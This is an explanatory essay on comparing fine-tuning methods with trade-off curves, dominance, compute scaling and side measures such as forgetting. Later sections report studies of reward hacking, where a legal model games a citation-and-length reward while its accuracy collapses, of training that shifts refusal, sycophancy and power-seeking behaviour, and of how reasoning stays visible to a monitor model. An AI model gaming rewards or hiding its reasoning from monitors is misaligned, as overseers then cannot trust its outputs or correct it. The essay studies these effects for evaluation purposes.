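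Like other failed runs, models past such a threshold don't lower the trade-off curve. But if a sweep tests only models past the threshold, its curve will be far too low. This looks like what happened with SFT on general knowledge with the 8B model, where the original settings gained less than the retuned ones and lost 33 points of earlier abilities. Shorter training may not help, because Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting begin early in training.

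### How far the retuning tests reinforcement learning

The retuned runs show that the SFT curves implied by some earlier comparisons were too low. They also show that SFT can learn substantially from off-policy answers without severe forgetting, so off-policy training isn't enough to cause it. They don't refute the claim that RL can have the better curve, because Joshi and colleagues ran only one configuration of GRPO in each of four settings. Traced curves are lower bounds, so other configurations might have learned more or forgotten less. SFT matched GRPO's gain and retained more in one setting, but that result compares a single model from each method and doesn't show that SFT's curve was as high across the range.

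*RL's Razor* is harder to dismiss as a tuning error, because its SFT sweep already included the learning rate of 0.00001 and the batch size of 16 that worked well in the retuned tool-use runs. Yet its chemistry results seem to conflict with those of Joshi and colleagues. *RL's Razor* found substantial forgetting at high accuracy, even with larger models. Joshi and colleagues used the same source of questions and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and SFT gained 34.6 points while its average on earlier abilities fell by 1.4. Their learning rate and batch size were also within the range that *RL's Razor* had searched. Differences in the training answers or the retention tests might explain the disagreement. Joshi and colleagues also had difficulty reproducing as much forgetting from SFT as the SDFT paper had reported, and they don't know why.

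The 1.4-point average also hides larger changes. Instruction following fell by nine points, while programming rose by almost six. Someone who needs the model to follow instructions would see much more forgetting than the average suggests.

The full sweeps in Joshi and colleagues' study compare SFT with SDFT, which learns on-policy but uses no reward, so they test the broader claim about on-policy training but not RL itself. SFT was competitive on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. With forgetting limited to three points, SDFT gained 18.5 points on the exam and SFT gained 7.3. With settings chosen by the sum of gain and retention, SDFT gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on earlier abilities, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Much of the difference in retention came from maths, where SFT lost about 19 points and SDFT about two. The sweeps covered 42 combinations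 of settings for SDFT and 21 for SFT, but this probably doesn't explain gaps of that size.

SDFT was also easier to tune safely. Besides the wider range of learning rates mentioned earlier, its losses past the severe threshold were smaller than SFT's, especially on tool use and the bar exam. This matters most to developers who can't test everything they want a model to retain, because they are less likely to do serious damage with SDFT. Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT costs about 1.3 times as much as SFT once they include testing, which may be reasonable for that protection. Their comparison doesn't show whether GRPO tolerates poor settings equally well, because they didn't sweep its settings.

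## When the curves cross or a measure is missing

When two trade-off curves cross, neither method dominates, but the curves can still help someone choose between them. In the running example, method A has models at (50, 70), (60, 68) and (70, 62), with task performance first and retention second, and method B has models at (50, 66), (60, 60) and (74, 50). A leads at every level of task performance up to 70, and B leads from there up to 74. An evaluator can report these two ranges so that readers can see which one includes the performance they need. Someone with a fixed limit on forgetting should choose B over A only if that limit allows retention to fall to 50.

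### How far a method is from dominating

The additive ε-indicator, introduced earlier as the uniform shift in A's scores that would make A weakly dominate B, shows how close a method comes to dominance. Its formula is

$$\varepsilon(A,B)=\max_{(p,s)\in S_B}\;\min_{(q,t)\in S_A}\;\max(p-q,\;s-t)$$

For each of B's models, we look for the model of A that needs the fewest extra points to match it on both measures. The B model that is hardest to match sets the indicator. Swapping the methods gives the indicator for B against A:

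| Model to match | Closest model of the other method | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| B's (50, 66) | A's (60, 68) | −2 |
| B's (60, 60) | A's (70, 62) | −2 |
| B's (74, 50) | A's (70, 62) | 4 |
| A's (50, 70) | B's (50, 66) | 4 |
| A's (60, 68) | B's (60, 60) | 8 |
| A's (70, 62) | B's (60, 60) | 10 |

A needs 4 points to weakly dominate B, and B needs 10 to weakly dominate A. (A negative entry means that the matching model has points to spare.) A therefore seems much closer to dominance, but this comparison treats a point of performance as equal to a point of retention. If we report performance as the number of correct answers on a 400-question test instead of as a percentage, A needs 16 points and B needs 12, so B seems closer even though the models are the same.

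### Almost dominance

An evaluator may want to ignore very small deficits. Method C from the earlier example has models at (60, 69) and (70, 60). Between levels 50 and 60, A trails C by one point of retention, and between 60 and 70 it leads by two. If we allow a deficit of up to one point at any level, A "almost" dominates C. Another rule limits the deficit's share of the total area between the curves. A's deficit covers 10 units of area and its lead covers 20, so the deficit's share is one third. With a 10% limit, A would not almost dominate C.

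With a tolerance, dominance also loses the properties that made it an ordering. If the tolerance is two points, A and C almost dominate each other. Deficits can also add up, so a developer who adopts ten new methods in turn, each losing at most one point of retention, could end up ten points down.

The main objection to a tolerance is that it requires a value judgement, which dominance avoided. A one-point tolerance is acceptable only to people who don't mind a one-point loss. Someone who needs performance of at least 60 and retention of at least 69 can use one of C's models but none of A's.

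Suppose a person's rating of a model rises by at most L for each point added to both scores. If the ε-indicator for A against C is δ, and δ is positive, then this person rates their favourite model from A at most Lδ below their favourite from C. For a weighted average L is 1, so an indicator of one point means a rating at most one point lower. There is no such limit for someone with a strict minimum requirement, because losing a fraction of a point can make a model unusable for them.

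This matters a lot for rare but serious failures. If the side measure is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, a fall from 99.9% to 98.9% is only one percentage point, but the model now complies with eleven times as many harmful requests.

Claiming dominance over a restricted range already involves a judgement about which levels matter, and a tolerance fixed and justified in advance is no worse. But the claim has to state the tolerance. "A dominates C to within one point of retention" is a useful result, and shortening it to "A dominates C" is a mistake.

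### Compute as a further measure

A method can also lead because it used more compute. We can treat compute as a third measure, with less being better, and draw a separate trade-off curve for each compute limit, using only the models that stayed within it. Method A weakly dominates method B on all three measures exactly when A's curve is at least as high as B's at every limit.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the order of methods can change with the budget. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor). They trained models mainly on maths problems and tested them every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. They then fitted a curve to the average success rate R as a function of compute C:

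$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

R₀ is the success rate before training, and R_max is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the method has made half its total gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. Some design choices changed the ceiling. For example, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Others, such as the order of the training problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

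Two invented methods show how this leads to a crossing. Both start at 0.20 with b = 1. Method D has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half of its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while method E has a ceiling of 0.60 and takes 4,000:

| GPU-hours | D's success rate | E's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4,000 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 32,000 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

A team that stops at 4,000 GPU-hours will rightly prefer D for budgets of that size, but D would be a poor choice for a laboratory with 32,000. These curves don't measure side effects such as forgetting, so even a method that led at every budget might forget more.

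### Measured and extrapolated leads

A lead at a given budget is measured if both methods have trained and tested models at that budget, and extrapolated if either method's figure comes from a fitted curve. Khatri and colleagues distinguish the two in their plots, which show the fitted part of each curve as a solid line, the extrapolated part as a dashed line, and the results of longer runs as separate marks. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted performance up to 100,000. They report similar agreement for stable training recipes, but a recipe that is stable within the fitted range can become unstable beyond it.

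Early results may also be a poor guide to the ceiling. Suppose E's ceiling were 0.40 and E reached half of its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours. Its success rate after 200 hours would be 0.218 instead of 0.219, a difference no ordinary test could detect. Yet E would never catch up with D, whereas with the higher ceiling it overtakes D at 8,000 hours. Data from the first 200 hours therefore couldn't settle whether the curves cross.

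Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, faced this problem when they studied small language models that play chess. They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

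$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\!\big(C_{\text{RL}}/C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

L is the model's loss after pretraining, N its number of parameters and T the number of tokens it was pretrained on. C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. A second fitted formula predicts L from N and T, so the law can score a recipe that nobody has trained. Shen and colleagues used 36 reinforcement learning runs on models of four sizes to score roughly 1.35 million recipes, covering 13 model sizes, 260 budgets and about 400 ways to divide each budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

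Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out all the runs of one model size, refitting it to the rest and predicting the missing results. The typical error was between 0.013 and 0.017 for the three smaller sizes but 0.048 for the largest, which had 680 million parameters. On a success rate, 0.048 is almost five percentage points, and they advise readers to expect at least as much error for still larger models. The errors for two recipes may partly cancel when we compare them, but a predicted lead of one or two percentage points at an untested size is still weak evidence. The law also can't predict that one recipe will lead at every level of compute if the two have different slopes, because their straight lines must cross somewhere.

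In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to language models and checked the predictions against later training. The accuracy of the predictions varied with the training data and the kind of task, so curves that forecast maths scores well may not do the same for coding or planning. An evaluator who extrapolates should state the largest budget at which both methods were tested, so that readers can tell the measured lead from the extrapolated one.

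### What another measure can change

If model x is at least as good as model y on three measures, it is at least as good on any two of them. Adding a third measure therefore can't make x dominate y if x was already worse on one of the first two, but it can end existing dominance. The same reasoning applies to methods. A third measure can create dominance only when x and y tie exactly on both original measures and x is better on the third.

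Dominance also becomes rarer as measures multiply. Suppose that two models' scores on k measures are independent, that the models are equally likely to lead on each, and that there are no ties. The probability that one of them dominates the other is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k}=2^{\,1-k}$$

If measures are independent and two models are equally likely to win on each, the chance that one model beats the other on every measure is 50% for two measures, 25% for three, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Having more models to choose from helps less as the number of measures grows. If a method has ten such models, the chance that at least one matches or beats a given rival on every measure is 94% with two measures and about 1% with ten. Real measures are rarely independent. Dominance is more common when they rise and fall together, and less common when gains on one tend to come with losses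 on another.

Cheng and colleagues show how adding a second measure can change a comparison. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on maths problems. They measured Pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, and Pass@1024, the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training most often raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024. In those cases, the trained model is better on Pass@1 alone, but neither model dominates when both measures are considered. Both measures improved with training on BoxNet, a planning task that the starting Qwen model rarely solved. Pass@1 rose by about 6 percentage points to 9.9%, and Pass@1024 rose by 17 points to 51.0%.

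For any single problem, the two measures rank models the same way, since a better chance on each attempt means a better chance of at least one success. Averaged over several problems, they can rank models differently. Suppose a test has two problems. One model solves each of them 10% of the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. The second model has the higher Pass@1, by 50% to 10%, but the first model is almost certain to solve both problems within 1,024 attempts, while the second still solves only one.

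Shen and colleagues found a similar conflict in chess. Reinforcement learning reliably improved success in one attempt, but for their larger models, extra pretraining often did more to improve success within 16 attempts. The best way to divide a budget between the two therefore depended on the measure.

### Behaviour that the curves leave out

A method can lead on accuracy and retained knowledge while making a model less safe in a way that nobody has measured. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, looked for such changes after training on maths or code. They started from four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, that had already been trained to follow instructions. Their tests covered 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy and expressed preferences for power. With four models, this gives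 60 comparisons between a trained model and its starting point, each averaged over the two training tasks:

| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change (points) | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Classed as shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Equivalent to the start, within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 |

GRPO changed behaviour less than SFT, but a smaller change isn't necessarily better. By the study's scoring, 28 of SFT's changes were improvements and 30 were losses, of about equal size. SFT's improvements therefore add up to roughly 150 points, half of 60 × 4.96. All of GRPO's changes, in both directions, add up to only about 92 points, so GRPO can't have matched SFT in every comparison and doesn't dominate it across these behaviours.

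GRPO's three clear shifts all occurred in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It became better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it made up facts more often. A plot of maths accuracy against general knowledge could fail to show any of these changes.

The study provides limited evidence about trade-off curves. Elcock and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task once, and matched the runs by the amount of training data rather than by task performance. The SFT runs on maths used a learning rate of 0.00002, twice the rate at which Joshi and colleagues found little forgetting on tool use, so a lower rate might have reduced the drift. In a sweep over two of the models, adding a KL penalty to SFT reduced the average change from 4.68 points without a penalty to 2.29 with the strongest one. The penalty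 pulled the models back towards their starting behaviour in general, so it undid some improvements as well as the damage.

Readers also need to check whether a higher or lower value is better for each score. The study defines corrigibility as accepting correction or shutdown by authorised operators, but its list of metrics marks a lower acceptance rate as better. Reversing the sign of a score can change which method leads, though not the size of the change.

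Accuracy also doesn't capture monitorability, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reveals what led to its answer. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked it during reinforcement learning on two small reasoning models. In most of their tests, they added a hint to a question and asked another model, the monitor, to judge from the written reasoning whether the hint had affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers that the monitor correctly identified multiplied by the share of unaffected answers that it correctly identified, so guessing by coin toss would score 0.25.

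Monitorability often rose early in training, but the size of the gain depended on the training data. The largest average gain in the first 300 steps was 0.17 for training on instructions and 0.06 for training on science. These figures are probably a little high, since each is the best of several checkpoints. Task performance did not reliably predict monitorability, as the correlation between them was positive for some combinations of model and subject and negative for others.

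Xiong and colleagues changed only the maximum answer length during maths training. Raising it from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved task performance but lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. Neither setting dominates when both measures count, although a developer who looked only at task performance would choose the longer limit. Training on very hard problems instead of a mixture lowered both task performance and monitorability, the latter to 0.21, so including monitorability did not change the ranking.

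### When the plotted score is gamed

A comparison can also fail because the score on one of the axes no longer measures what it stands for. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions with GRPO. The reward depended on the number of citations, legal terms and words in an answer and took no account of whether the answer was right. They also computed a "Confidence Theater Score" from the same three features, as a measure of how lawyerly an answer looks. Early in the run they recorded these values:

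| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Confidence Theater Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.890 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.916 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.937 | 0.333 |

If someone used the proxy reward as task performance and mistook the Confidence Theater Score for a side measure of quality, each checkpoint would dominate the previous one, even though true accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.333. The score can't serve as a check on the reward because both increase with the same features. A useful side measure has to depend on something the reward doesn't include, such as whether the answer is correct.

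However, the three checkpoints are not enough to draw a trade-off curve. They all come from the first tenth of a single 476-step run, so we can't tell from them where accuracy peaked or what other settings would have produced. The 17-point fall amounts to 14 fewer correct answers on an 84-question test. If we treat the two tests as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so the fall is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

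The KL figures are more likely to be averages per token than totals for whole answers, in which case the model's total divergence from its starting point was much larger than the reported figures. If they were totals, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy between steps 15 and 45 to about 8 points on the prompts where the divergence was measured, but the observed fall is twice that.

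By the end of training, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most of the drop came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a verdict in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The prompt called for the verdict at the end, responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the reward favoured longer responses, so the text tended to reach the limit before the verdict. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had learned to avoid giving a verdict or was cut off before it could. Testing the same weights with a higher token limit would help separate the two explanations. It would also add an operating point to the method's trade-off curve, possibly with much higher accuracy.
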